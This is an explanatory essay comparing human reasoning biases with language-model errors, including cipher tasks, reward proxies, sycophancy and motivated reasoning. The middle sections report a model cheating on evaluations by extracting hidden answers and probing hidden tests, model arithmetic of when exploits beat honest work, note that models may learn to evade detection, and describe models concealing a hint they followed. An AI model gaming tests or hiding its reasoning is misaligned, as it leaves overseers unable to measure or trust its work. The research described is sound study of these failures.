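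In the added training, thousands of documents supported the implanted facts that withstood argument, and few or none contradicted them. True facts become stable in a similar way, and a model should not give up the real law of gravity after four turns of clever argument. The resistance is a fault only because the documents were false. A person who had read only those documents might reasonably believe them too.

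So models, like people, can pick up false beliefs through exposure. Their false beliefs can also resist correction, but the similarity is mainly in the outcome, and the cause appears to be different. None of these studies compared a claim that forbids doubt with an ordinary false claim repeated equally often. If the claim that forbids doubt proved harder to correct in a model, the properties Stanovich describes would matter for models too.

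## Minds and models outside the environment that shaped them

A mental process can work well in the environment where it developed and cause errors in another, much as a person who reasons well can still believe something false after reading only false documents. Psychologists call this evolutionary mismatch when the process evolved under conditions that no longer hold. For example, people crave fatty food because their ancestors lived where it was scarce and its calories were valuable, but the same craving is harmful where fatty food is cheap and plentiful.

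Psychologists also argue that, with or without a change in the environment, natural selection favors genes that leave more copies of themselves, even at the expense of the animal that carries them. Suppose the males of a species can either fight over mates or avoid fighting. Half the fighters die without offspring, and the survivors have five each. Males that avoid fighting have two each. Fighters therefore average 2.5 offspring, so selection favors fighting even though it kills half the males that do it.

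average offspring of a fighter = 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

average offspring of a male that avoids fighting = 2

Genes for fighting will spread, even though a male that wanted to stay alive would do better not to fight. Returning to the ancestral environment would make the craving for fat useful again, but fighting would still spread a male's genes at the risk of his life.

Stanovich describes this conflict in *The Robot's Rebellion*. The robots are people, whom he calls "vehicles" for genes, a term from Richard Dawkins. The genes' "goals" are the outcomes that selection has favored. In Beautiful Minds, Stanovich locates these goals in the autonomous mind and argues that people need decoupling to pursue their own goals. For instance, someone with a strong urge for revenge can imagine not having it and ask whether they would prefer that.

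Stanovich argues that people should examine the goals evolution gave them before accepting them. A goal's evolutionary origin is not a reason to reject it. Selection probably favored parents who loved their children, and most parents are glad to have that love.

### Good rules in the wrong setting

Herbert Simon compared rational behavior to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the environment and the person's computing capacity. Gerd Gigerenzer, Peter Todd and their colleagues developed this idea into the study of ecological rationality, the fit between a simple rule of judgment and the environment in which people use it. They argue that many supposed errors come from good rules that psychologists tested in the wrong setting.

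Gigerenzer and Todd argue that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complicated one if it suits the environment. This goes further than the argument that shortcuts are the best use of limited resources even though they may be less accurate.

One such rule is the recognition heuristic, which Gigerenzer studied with Daniel Goldstein. When asked which of two foreign cities is larger, a person who has heard of only one chooses that one. Suppose someone recognizes 50 of 100 cities and the examiner picks pairs at random. The accuracy figures below are only an illustration.

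| Cities the person recognizes | Share of pairs | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| One of the two | 50.5% | 80%, by choosing the familiar one |
| Both | 24.75% | 60%, from other knowledge |
| Neither | 24.75% | 50%, by guessing |

overall accuracy = .505 × .80 + .2475 × .60 + .2475 × .50 = .68

A person who recognizes all 100 cities can never use the rule and, with otherwise the same knowledge, would be right only 60 percent of the time. Recognizing fewer cities helps here because large cities appear in the news more often, so not having heard of a city is evidence that it is small.

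Stanovich replies by distinguishing benign from hostile environments. A benign environment contains cues that simple rules can use, and nobody is trying to exploit the people who rely on them. In a hostile environment, the cues mislead, or other people arrange them for their own advantage. Suppose people are choosing between investment funds, and bad funds advertise the most, so the familiar fund is the better one only 40 percent of the time. The recognition heuristic's overall accuracy then falls from 68 to 47 percent, which is worse than guessing. Someone who knows all the funds is still right 60 percent of the time.

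Gigerenzer and Todd could accept this example, since they never claimed that a rule works everywhere. Stanovich agrees that automatic processes give sensible answers in the vast majority of cases. They differ over how much the exceptions matter, which depends on how often people face hostile environments and whether they notice in time to stop relying on the rule. The recognition heuristic itself gives no warning, because an advertised name feels just as familiar as one from the news.

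The distinction also helps explain why intelligent people make these errors. Stanovich considers intelligence tests more benign than heuristics-and-biases problems, because the tests' items often have no tempting wrong answer and their instructions try to remove ambiguity. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of how someone will do when cues are misleading.

Ambiguity can also make a reasonable answer look like an error. In the Linda problem, some people may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 study, 85 percent of people rated "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller." When the second option specified a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, 57 percent still did. The misreading may therefore account for about a third of the errors.

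Stanovich and West also found that people who made the error scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT than those who avoided it. If the error came only from a sensible reading of the question, less able students would have little reason to make it more often. But more able students may be better at guessing which reading a psychologist intends.

### Counting cases instead of multiplying probabilities

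The best-known experiments on ecological rationality use medical problems that people usually get wrong. People have always been able to learn about risks by noticing cases one at a time, but probabilities and percentages are recent inventions. *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* describes the natural frequency hypothesis, according to which human minds are tuned to counts gathered this way.

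The virus problem, in which 1 person in 1,000 is infected and 5 percent of healthy people get a false alarm, becomes much easier in counts. Among 1,000 people:

- 1 person has the virus and tests positive.
- About 50 of the 999 healthy people also test positive.

So 1 in 51 people who test positive has the virus, or about 2 percent, which is the answer that Bayes' rule gives.

Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage tested restatements of this kind in 1995. One of their problems used these numbers:

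| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests positive | 8 | 95 | 103 |
| Tests negative | 2 | 895 | 897 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The chance that someone who tests positive has the disease is 8 in 103, or about 8 percent. With probabilities, the same answer takes more work:

0.01 × 0.80 / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.078

Counts like these are called natural frequencies because they come from following a single group of people, so they preserve how common the disease is. Someone could also say that 10 in 1,000 people have the disease and the test detects 800 in every 1,000 cases. These are counts too, but they come from two different groups, so the reader still has to multiply to combine them.

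Leda Cosmides and John Tooby published a similar experiment in 1996, with a medical problem that had the same numbers as the virus problem. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) describes a meta-analysis meant to reconcile 20 years of such research. McDowell and Jacobs published the full version in 2017, and *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) reports its main result. The table gives the share of people who solved the problems in each format.

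| Research | Probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995 | 16% | 46% |
| Cosmides and Tooby, 1996 | 12% | 76% |
| Meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, 2017 | 4% | 24% |

Natural frequencies helped much more in the early experiments than they did on average in later research. Even so, in the meta-analysis they made people about six times as likely to find the answer, without any lesson in probability. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) found that the format also helps with problems more complicated than the standard case of one test and one disease.

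Some of what looks like a gap in people's knowledge therefore comes from how the information is presented. But three quarters of people still failed in the easier format, so presentation can't be the whole explanation. Weber and colleagues suggest that some people have a "frequency phobia", a reluctance to work with the counts even when the problem supplies them.

### Why the counts help

Better performance with counts does not show that minds evolved to use them. According to the nested-sets account, natural frequencies help because they make the relations between groups visible. A reader can see that the 8 people who are ill and test positive are among the 103 who test positive, and so can see to divide 8 by 103. A diagram that showed one group inside the other should help for the same reason, even if minds did not evolve to use diagrams.

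A related explanation is that counts require fewer mental steps. With probabilities, a person has to subtract 0.01 from 1, multiply twice, add the two products and divide. With natural frequencies, they only have to add 8 and 95 and divide 8 by the total.

In *Ecological rationality or nested sets*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer used differences in how people think to compare the evolutionary account with the nested-sets account. If natural frequencies trigger an automatic process that everyone has inherited, a person's usual way of thinking should matter little. If people have to work out how the groups fit together, those who reason more analytically should do better. Sirota and colleagues found that these differences predicted performance, which favors the nested-sets account.

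The benefit of natural frequencies can also depend on numerical skill. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave problems in both formats to 342 college students. Natural frequencies helped on average, but mainly among students with high numeracy, and the researchers suggest that people need a certain level of numeracy to use them. Stanovich and West reported nearly the opposite for problems like Linda's, where counts greatly reduced the gap between more and less able students. The arithmetic may explain why the results differ. A person asked how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers only has to see that one group contains the other. A medical problem still requires them to add and divide the right numbers.

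The other accounts explain the improvement with fewer assumptions, though people might also have an evolved sense of frequency and still need to think about how to use it. Either way, a doctor who explains a test result in natural frequencies will probably help more patients understand it.

### Models outside their training text

The environment that shapes a language model is mostly text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) recommend studying a model as biologists study an animal, by asking what problem it developed to solve. One of their examples is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year and finds them months later. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a related bird that depends much less on stored seeds.

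Following the psychologist John Anderson, McCoy and colleagues describe the problem that shaped a system by the system's goal, its environment and the limits on its computation. For a language model, these are predicting the next word, the text it learns from and the design of its network. People then use the model for other tasks, such as arithmetic, to which it may be poorly suited. McCoy and colleagues compare this to human back pain, which some biologists trace partly to a body that evolved for walking on four legs.

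"Embers of Autoregression" predicted that a model would be more accurate when the task, the input and the correct answer were all common in text, even if anyone could find the single right answer by following a rule. The paper tested this with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well" becomes "Jryy", and moving each letter back 13 places recovers it. A shift of 12 is no harder in principle, but a shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet.

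The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded a shift-cipher sentence containing the phrase "not exactly planned from the beginning" when the letters were shifted by 13 places. When the shift was 12, it answered, "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The same model correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a calculation with no special use, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. The table shows how probability affected its accuracy.

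| Task for GPT-4 (2023) | What varied | More probable | Less probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | The version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding a sentence with a shift of 13 | The input | 21% | 11% |

Input probability generally mattered less than output probability. This makes sense for a system that answers by predicting text, because familiar answers are easier to produce.

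Bayes' rule shows how a preference for common text can override a cipher. Suppose that a model's imperfect decoding favors the correct sentence over a wrong one by 10 to 1, but the wrong sentence is 50 times as common in text:

odds in favor of the correct sentence = 10 × 1/50 = 0.2

probability of the correct sentence = 0.2 / 1.2 ≈ 17%

If the two sentences were equally common, the same decoding would give the correct one a probability of 91 percent. This example is an illustration, not a measurement of GPT-4. A model that decodes ciphers this way gives too much weight to how common a sentence is, whereas people solving the virus problem tend to give too little weight to how common the disease is.

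A model's preference for likely text is useful in most of its work. If someone types "teh cat", the model should read it as "the cat". The same preference caused an error when GPT-4 had to swap certain words in a meaningless string, because it rearranged the string into something closer to an English sentence. Gigerenzer and Todd's description of human errors fits this case well, since the model applied a good rule in the wrong setting. But GPT-4 probably did not copy the error from people, because a person who knew the rule would have little reason to turn a cipher into a sentence about the apocalypse.

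### Does training to reason remove the mismatch?

A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of these tests with o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. The model did much better than earlier ones, especially on rare versions of common tasks. It was right 100 percent of the time when it formed acronyms from the first letter of each word, the usual way, and 99.9 percent of the time when it used the second letter.

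However, o1-preview used far more reasoning tokens for the unusual acronyms, so they were apparently harder for it. When the researchers made the problems harder, its accuracy also began to depend on how common the task was. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", so that it had to compare later letters, it sorted them substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse.

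The model was still more accurate when the answer was more probable. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. The gap was 45 percentage points, compared with 38 for GPT-4. Reasoning training raised accuracy throughout but did not narrow this gap.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could still affect the result in two ways. The model writes its reasoning by predicting text, so its intermediate steps may be biased toward common words. It may also rate a line of reasoning as more plausible because it leads to a more familiar answer. They propose giving models tools that don't rely on probability, such as a program that applies the cipher exactly.

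Both models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of how well models decode ciphers in 2026. More recently, Vo and colleagues found that Olmo-3 tended to pick 42 when asked for a random number, which suggests that the frequencies of training text still affect some answers. But that question had no correct answer, so the result does not show how often text frequencies now cause errors on problems that have one.

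### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A model can also fail on familiar tasks if its training rewarded something other than what its developers wanted. Developers can't measure every quality they care about, so they reward a measurable substitute, called a proxy. For a programming task, they might want a program that works but reward code that passes a set of tests.

The philosopher Travis LaCroix compares misalignment in AI systems to the problem of hiring a lawyer or an employee, whose aims may differ from the client's or employer's. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, according to BSPS, the review site of the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. It usually arises only when the agent knows something the principal doesn't, since otherwise the principal could write a contract to prevent it. LaCroix identifies three sources of misalignment in AI systems, one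 of which is the use of proxies that fail to match the true objective.

The effect of a poor proxy can be calculated in the same way as the effect of fighting on the number of offspring. Suppose that a model's honest attempts at a programming task pass the tests 60 percent of the time, while exploiting a flaw in the tests passes 95 percent of the time. If passing earns 1 point, training will favor the exploit. Now suppose that a checker catches the exploit with probability *d* and gives it no points:

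expected reward for the exploit = 0.95 × (1 − d)

An honest attempt earns more only if 0.95 × (1 − d) < 0.60

d > 0.37

If honest attempts at a task pass only 20 percent of the time, the checker has to catch 79 percent of exploits. The incentive to cheat is therefore greatest on tasks that the model can't yet do.

A June 2026 evaluation shows the behavior in a current model but does not establish its cause. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports a 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test includes more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

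METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits flaws in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's estimate of the model's ability depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

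| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

When the model cheated on a task, its attempt doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes that it couldn't, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. Leaving these attempts out avoids both assumptions, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

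Rewards for passing tests during training could explain the cheating, but METR did not examine how OpenAI had trained the model. METR notes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions in response.

Exploiting a test is different from making an error of reasoning. If the aim is a high score, extracting the hidden answer can be a good way to get one. It is a failure only by the standard of the people who wanted the task done properly. Similarly, people who use contraception avoid the reproduction that natural selection favors, and few people would call them irrational for it.

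Some writers on AI treat contraception as a warning. Evolution selected people for reproduction but produced people who deliberately avoid it, so training might likewise produce AI systems with goals their developers did not intend. The forum post *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* disputes the premise, arguing that humans are an enormous success by evolution's standard and have probably always known some form of birth control. Both sides have a point, because a species can flourish while many of its members pursue goals that selection did not favor. But a single species is weak evidence about AI training, and developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect a model and change its rewards.

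### Could an AI reject the goals it was given?

Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that an AI could also come to reject its developers' goals by thinking about them. Their 2024 paper, *Existentialist risk and value misalignment*, builds on *The Robot's Rebellion*. Stanovich gives the argument in Beautiful Minds, and its steps are roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence includes what the philosopher Charles Taylor calls strong evaluation, the ability to judge whether one's own desires are worth having.
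2. Anyone with this ability can make existential choices, which change what they most deeply value.
3. The values a person holds after such a choice may conflict with the values they held before it.
4. An AI with truly human-like intelligence would therefore be able to abandon the values its developers gave it.

In *Existentialist Risk*, a podcast episode with Tubert and Tiehen, Blackman summarizes their conclusion as being that such an AI cannot be aligned with human values. The ability that Stanovich thinks lets people escape their genes' goals would let an AI escape its developers' goals. People see the human's escape as freedom and the AI's as a danger, largely because they identify with the person in one case and the developer in the other.

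Stanovich concludes that truly human-like AI will necessarily entail misalignment, but his argument supports only the weaker conclusion that it could. Being able to change one's values doesn't mean that one will. Many people examine their deepest values and keep them. An AI might do the same, particularly since it would have to judge each value by its other values, which its developers would also have given it.

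The first step is also doubtful when applied to useful AI. A system could write software or discover drugs without asking whether its goals are worth having, so developers might build very capable systems that lack strong evaluation. Tubert and Tiehen could reply that such a system would not have human-like intelligence. That is true, but then their argument would not apply to it. The argument is also not needed to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, since a model can learn to exploit tests without reconsidering any of its values.

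### What retraining can change

Human biology adapts slowly. People began farming roughly 10,000 years ago, about 400 generations at 25 years each, while cheap doughnuts have existed for only a few generations. Developers, however, can retrain a model in months and choose what it learns from. If a model does badly on unusual ciphers, they can train it on thousands of them or give it a program that decodes them.

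People and models both rely on processes that developed in one environment and may fail in another. As this explanation predicts, the accuracy of GPT-4 and o1-preview changed with the probability of the text. The difference is that developers may be able to fix a particular mismatch in a model once they find it. They may not find it, though, because few people try unusual tasks.

Hostile environments are harder to correct for because the people who exploit a model can adapt too. Someone who learns that a model relies on a certain kind of web page can write more pages of that kind, much as a bad investment fund can buy more advertising. Retraining removes the current weakness but gives these people a reason to look for another.

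Retraining can leave a poor proxy in place, because the new training also needs something to reward. If developers penalize only the exploits they catch, the model is still rewarded for the others. In the programming example, training would still favor any exploit that the checker catches less than 37 percent of the time, so the model could learn to cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

METR similarly says that it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less than GPT-5.6 Sol, because they may have learned to evade detection. It is reassured that Sol's misbehavior was fairly obvious and that OpenAI detected and reported it. It also approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could push a model to hide its intentions.

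## Reasoning toward a wanted conclusion

Training with a poor reward can teach a model to aim at something other than the right answer. People also want things besides the right answer, such as good news about their health or a win for their political party. In motivated reasoning, a person's wish for a certain conclusion biases their thinking and makes it less accurate.

### How a wish affects reasoning

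In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, Kunda (1990) distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular conclusion. She argued that people with an accuracy goal favor the memories, beliefs and rules of inference that seem most appropriate, while people with a directional goal favor those that seem most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

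According to Kunda, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can build one. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures. They don't notice that their search of memory was one-sided, or that other memories would have supported the opposite conclusion.

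In an experiment by Klein and Kunda, people saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a quiz, and others their opponent. Those who expected an opponent thought he knew less history. They also thought that the average student was better at the quiz and that luck mattered more, both of which make a perfect score less impressive. But even they rated him above average, because they could not completely explain away the score.

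A wish can also affect which rule people apply. Ginossar and Trope used a problem in which a witness says that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Suppose that 15 percent of the cars in question are green and the witness identifies colors correctly 80 percent of the time:

P(green | witness says green) = .15 × .80 / (.15 × .80 + .85 × .20) = .41

When people estimate the chance that a car in an accident was green, they usually ignore how common green cars are. When Ginossar and Trope asked people to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they took this into account and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. The role led them to a better answer, even though it gave them a reason to want a low estimate rather than an accurate one. Kunda adds that the role may simply have made them think harder, since the experiment didn't test whether they would also consider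 how common green cars were when doing so hurt their client.

People may also demand more proof of an unwelcome claim. Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups were more critical of the methods of the study that contradicted their view, citing faults such as a small sample. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes two possible explanations. People may apply different rules to welcome and unwelcome evidence, or they may accept welcome evidence quickly and examine only unwelcome evidence closely, and both could happen at once.

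Wanting to be accurate often reduces bias. In experiments by Philip Tetlock, people who expected to justify their judgments were less biased, but only if they knew they would have to do so before they saw the evidence. Kunda suspected that a strong wish for accuracy could increase bias in people who also want a particular answer, because they might put the extra effort into defending that answer.

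### Myside bias and intelligence

Myside bias is the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. It overlaps with motivated reasoning, but the term describes a pattern in people's judgments, whether or not the pattern arises because they want the belief to be true.

*Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) describes an experiment that gave American students one of two versions of a problem. Some read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering banning it. Others read the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and a possible ban in Germany. The figure was the real one for the Explorer.

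| Students who thought that | German car in the United States | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| the country should ban the car | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| the car should not be allowed on the streets like other cars | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Some of the difference could have an innocent explanation, such as reluctance to tell another country what to ban. More surprisingly, students above the median in intelligence showed the effect as much as those below it.

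In 2007, Stanovich and West reported similar results from two experiments with 1,484 university students. They compared groups whose circumstances gave them different views, such as smokers and nonsmokers judging the risks of secondhand smoke. In eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that more intelligent students were less biased. The students' narrow range of ability would have weakened any correlation between intelligence and bias, but several correlations were zero, not just low.

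Intelligence does help people resist belief bias, which looks similar. The difference may come from the instructions. In a typical test of belief bias, people judge this argument:

All things that are smoked are good for the health. Cigarettes are smoked. Therefore, cigarettes are good for the health.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The instructions tell people to assume that the premises are true, which warns them to set aside what they know. Intelligent people are better at doing that once they know they should. Nobody told the students in the car experiment to ignore which country made the car, so they had to realize for themselves that they should. Stanovich's three-level model predicts this pattern.

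### Are numerate people more biased?

If intelligence doesn't reduce the bias, it could even increase it by making people better at finding faults in unwelcome evidence. Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013). They gave people a table of results from a trial of a skin cream, much like this invented one:

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse | Share that improved |
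|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 45 | 5 | 90% |

A larger share of patients improved without the cream, but readers may conclude that it works because 150 is the largest number in the table. Other participants saw the same kind of table, labeled as data on whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns.

Numerate people did better on the skin cream problem. On gun control, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics, so the political gap was wider among them than among less numerate people. Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy. They proposed that people check the percentages only when an answer doesn't suit their politics, and that only numerate people can check them well.

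A larger replication by Emil Persson and colleagues in 2021, with an analysis planned in advance, did not clearly reproduce the wider gap among numerate people, so the effect is uncertain. Hutmacher and colleagues cite similarly mixed results for related abilities. In some studies, people with better scientific reasoning were less biased. In others, people used their abilities to defend what they already thought, and still others found no stable differences between individuals. There is better evidence that intelligence gives little protection against myside bias than that it makes the bias worse.

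### Wishes or prior beliefs?

In all these political experiments, it is hard to tell whether people's answers come from their wishes or their prior beliefs, because people usually want their political beliefs to be true. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, among others, have argued that different prior beliefs could produce the pattern without any wish.

Suppose two people read a study reporting that a policy works. Before reading it, one was 90 percent sure that the policy works and the other thought the chance was only 10 percent. Both think there is an even chance that the study is sound. A sound study always gets the right answer, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the study is sound is then:

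for the first person = .5 × .9 / (.5 × .9 + .5 × .5) = .64

for the second person = .5 × .1 / (.5 × .1 + .5 × .5) = .17

The second person trusts the study much less, though neither person wants the policy to work or to fail. This distrust can be reasonable, just as a chemist is right to suspect an error when a student's experiment contradicts a well-established law. The second person still learns from the study, and now puts the chance that the policy works at 25 percent.

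In this simple model, two equally good studies with opposite results would cancel out and leave both people where they started. Prior beliefs therefore do not easily explain why the people in the capital punishment experiment became more extreme after reading both studies, although a more complicated model of their beliefs might account for it.

Kunda was aware of the problem in 1990 and had designed a study to reduce it. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine, and so had the most to lose if the claim was true, were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men's consumption made no such difference, although men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine beforehand.

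Random assignment provides even better evidence. Klein and Kunda randomly chose who would face the man as an opponent, so the two groups should not have differed in their prior beliefs about him. Researchers can't randomly assign people a political party. Celniker and Ditto (2024) instead asked people separately whether they thought a policy was effective and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of an invented study. Some knew the study's results and others did not. According to Hutmacher and colleagues, both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias, but they warn that separate questions may not fully distinguish the two, since people may believe something because they want it to be true.

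### What could act as a motive in a model?

Kunda defined motivation as any wish, desire or preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, and left open how the mind represents it. Under this broad definition, a model might have a motive if something in its training or prompt made it more likely to reach one conclusion regardless of the evidence. There are three main candidates for such an influence.

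Reward for approval could make a model sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with the user against the evidence. Suppose a user has a wrong opinion, and a judge compares an answer that agrees with it and an answer that corrects it. The judge checks the facts with probability *c* and then prefers the correction. A judge who doesn't check prefers the agreeable answer:

chance that the judge prefers agreement = 1 − c

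chance that the judge prefers the correction = c

If judges check less than half the time, training favors agreeing with the wrong opinion. This hypothetical example shows how sycophancy could develop without anyone wanting a dishonest model.

Reward for task success usually acts more like an accuracy goal, because a program checks the answer. It favors a false conclusion only when the check is faulty or rewards guessing.

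Assigning a model a persona, such as "you are a conservative voter", makes it more likely to produce text that such a person would write, but doesn't change the trained network.

### Repeating human experiments on models

*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to motives as people do. The study repeated four political experiments, originally run with 8,558 participants, on ten models, including GPT-4o mini (2024), o3-mini (2025) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025).

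One of the experiments, originally run by Toby Bolsen and colleagues, concerned a 2007 American energy law. The researchers told some people they would later have to justify their party affiliation, which was meant to strengthen their wish to agree with their party. They told others they would have to justify their opinion of the law, which was meant to encourage accuracy. The first group moved toward their party's position, while the second answered much like people who received neither instruction.

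Pate and colleagues compared models with people using Kendall's tau, which measures whether two sets of results put the experimental conditions in the same order. Ignoring ties, it is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

No model had a strong positive correlation with people on any of the four experiments. The highest was .53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, which means it ordered about 76 percent of the pairs of conditions as people did. On an experiment about oil drilling and immigration, the same model scored −.26. Asking some of the models to explain their answers did not produce the human pattern either.

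The comparison is a limited test of motives because the conditions often differed in their information and arguments as well as in the motive they were meant to create. A model could therefore match people by responding to the arguments, or differ from them for reasons unrelated to motives. Telling a model to justify its party affiliation is also unlikely to strengthen its party loyalty, since it has no party. Only three of the ten models answered often enough to be included in all four experiments.

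Pate and colleagues also found that the models' opinions followed their ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the experiment on drilling and immigration, the correlation was .79 in people and between .38 and .77 in the models. Pate and colleagues treat the weaker correlation as a sign that the models are less consistent. But motivated reasoning would also produce a strong correlation, since people who want to support a policy may rate the arguments for it more highly.

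### Personas and partisan text

Giving a model a persona might supply the party loyalty it otherwise lacks. Saloni Dash and colleagues reached that conclusion in their 2025 paper, *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. But when Pate and colleagues gave some of their models demographic personas in an experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, the models still did not reproduce the human results. The two studies used different personas and tasks, so they do not directly contradict each other. A stated political affiliation makes it clear which side the model should take, whereas a list of demographic facts may not.

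Even a strong persona effect might be only imitation. The training text contains many arguments by partisans who dismiss unwelcome evidence, so a model playing a partisan would likely dismiss it too, much as models playing careless people gave careless answers to trick questions.

*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that giving a model the persona of a physically disabled person, rather than an able-bodied one, lowered its scores on reasoning tests by an average of 33 percent. One of the models tested was ChatGPT-3.5 (2023). Disability has no bearing on such questions, and the character would have no reason to want a wrong answer. The model was most likely imitating a stereotype from its training text.

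People can imitate a motive too. Those who answered as the car company's lawyer had nothing to gain from a low estimate, but the role still changed the rule they used. A model with a persona is more like them than like the women in the caffeine study, who would have had to worry about their own health if they believed the article.

### Sycophancy and conclusions that come first

Models can be sycophantic even without a persona. The open models that Gupta and colleagues tested often gave up a correct answer when a user suggested a wrong one. It is harder to tell whether a model's written reasoning leads to the wrong answer or only defends it.

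Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied this in Qwen3-8B (2025), Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Gemma-3-4B (2025). They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and used three kinds of hint:

- a statement that an expert had indicated a certain answer
- an earlier reply, apparently from the model itself, that gave the answer
- a hidden label in the question that marked an option as correct

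A response counted as motivated if the model chose the suggested answer with the hint but a different one without it. Among the hints, the apparent earlier reply changed the most answers and the hidden label the fewest.

Some of the behavior labeled "motivated" could be reasonable. An expert's opinion is evidence, so a model that is unsure should give it some weight. The second kind of hint came with a request for the model to explain its reasoning, which it may have taken as a request to defend the answer. The stronger sign of a problem is that models often argued for the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, as if they would have reached that answer anyway.

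The models followed hints more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems. Kunda's account predicts this for people, because a wrong answer is easier to justify when the question is loosely defined. But the models may also have been less certain of the common-sense answers, which would make them easier to sway whether or not a wrong answer was easy to justify.

Mirtaheri and Belkin looked for conclusions that came before the reasoning by recording each model's internal activity after it read the question but before it wrote its first reasoning token. They trained a separate program, called a probe, to predict from this activity whether the model would switch to the suggested answer. They used only responses that did not mention the hint. Given one response that switched and one that did not, the probe rated the one that switched as more likely to do so 65 to 82 percent of the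 time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

So something in the network already differed before the written reasoning began. The probe could have detected uncertainty about the answer rather than a fixed conclusion, just as a pollster can predict which voters are likely to change their minds before they do. If so, the written reasoning could still have determined the result.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also tested whether a probe could identify which option the hint had suggested at different points in the reasoning. For Qwen on general knowledge questions with an expert hint, the probe's accuracy started at 99 percent, fell in the middle to near the 25 percent expected from guessing, and rose to 95 percent near the end. The model apparently returned to the hint as it approached its answer, although its text never mentioned the hint. However, probes could also identify the hint when the model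 did not follow it, so this information alone does not determine the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether it influences the answer. Testing that would require altering the model's internal activity and seeing whether the answer changed.

In Kunda's account, people search for a justification for the conclusion they want, and give up that conclusion if they can't find one. If a model's conclusion turned out to be fixed in advance, the process would be different, because the justification it wrote would have no influence on the conclusion.

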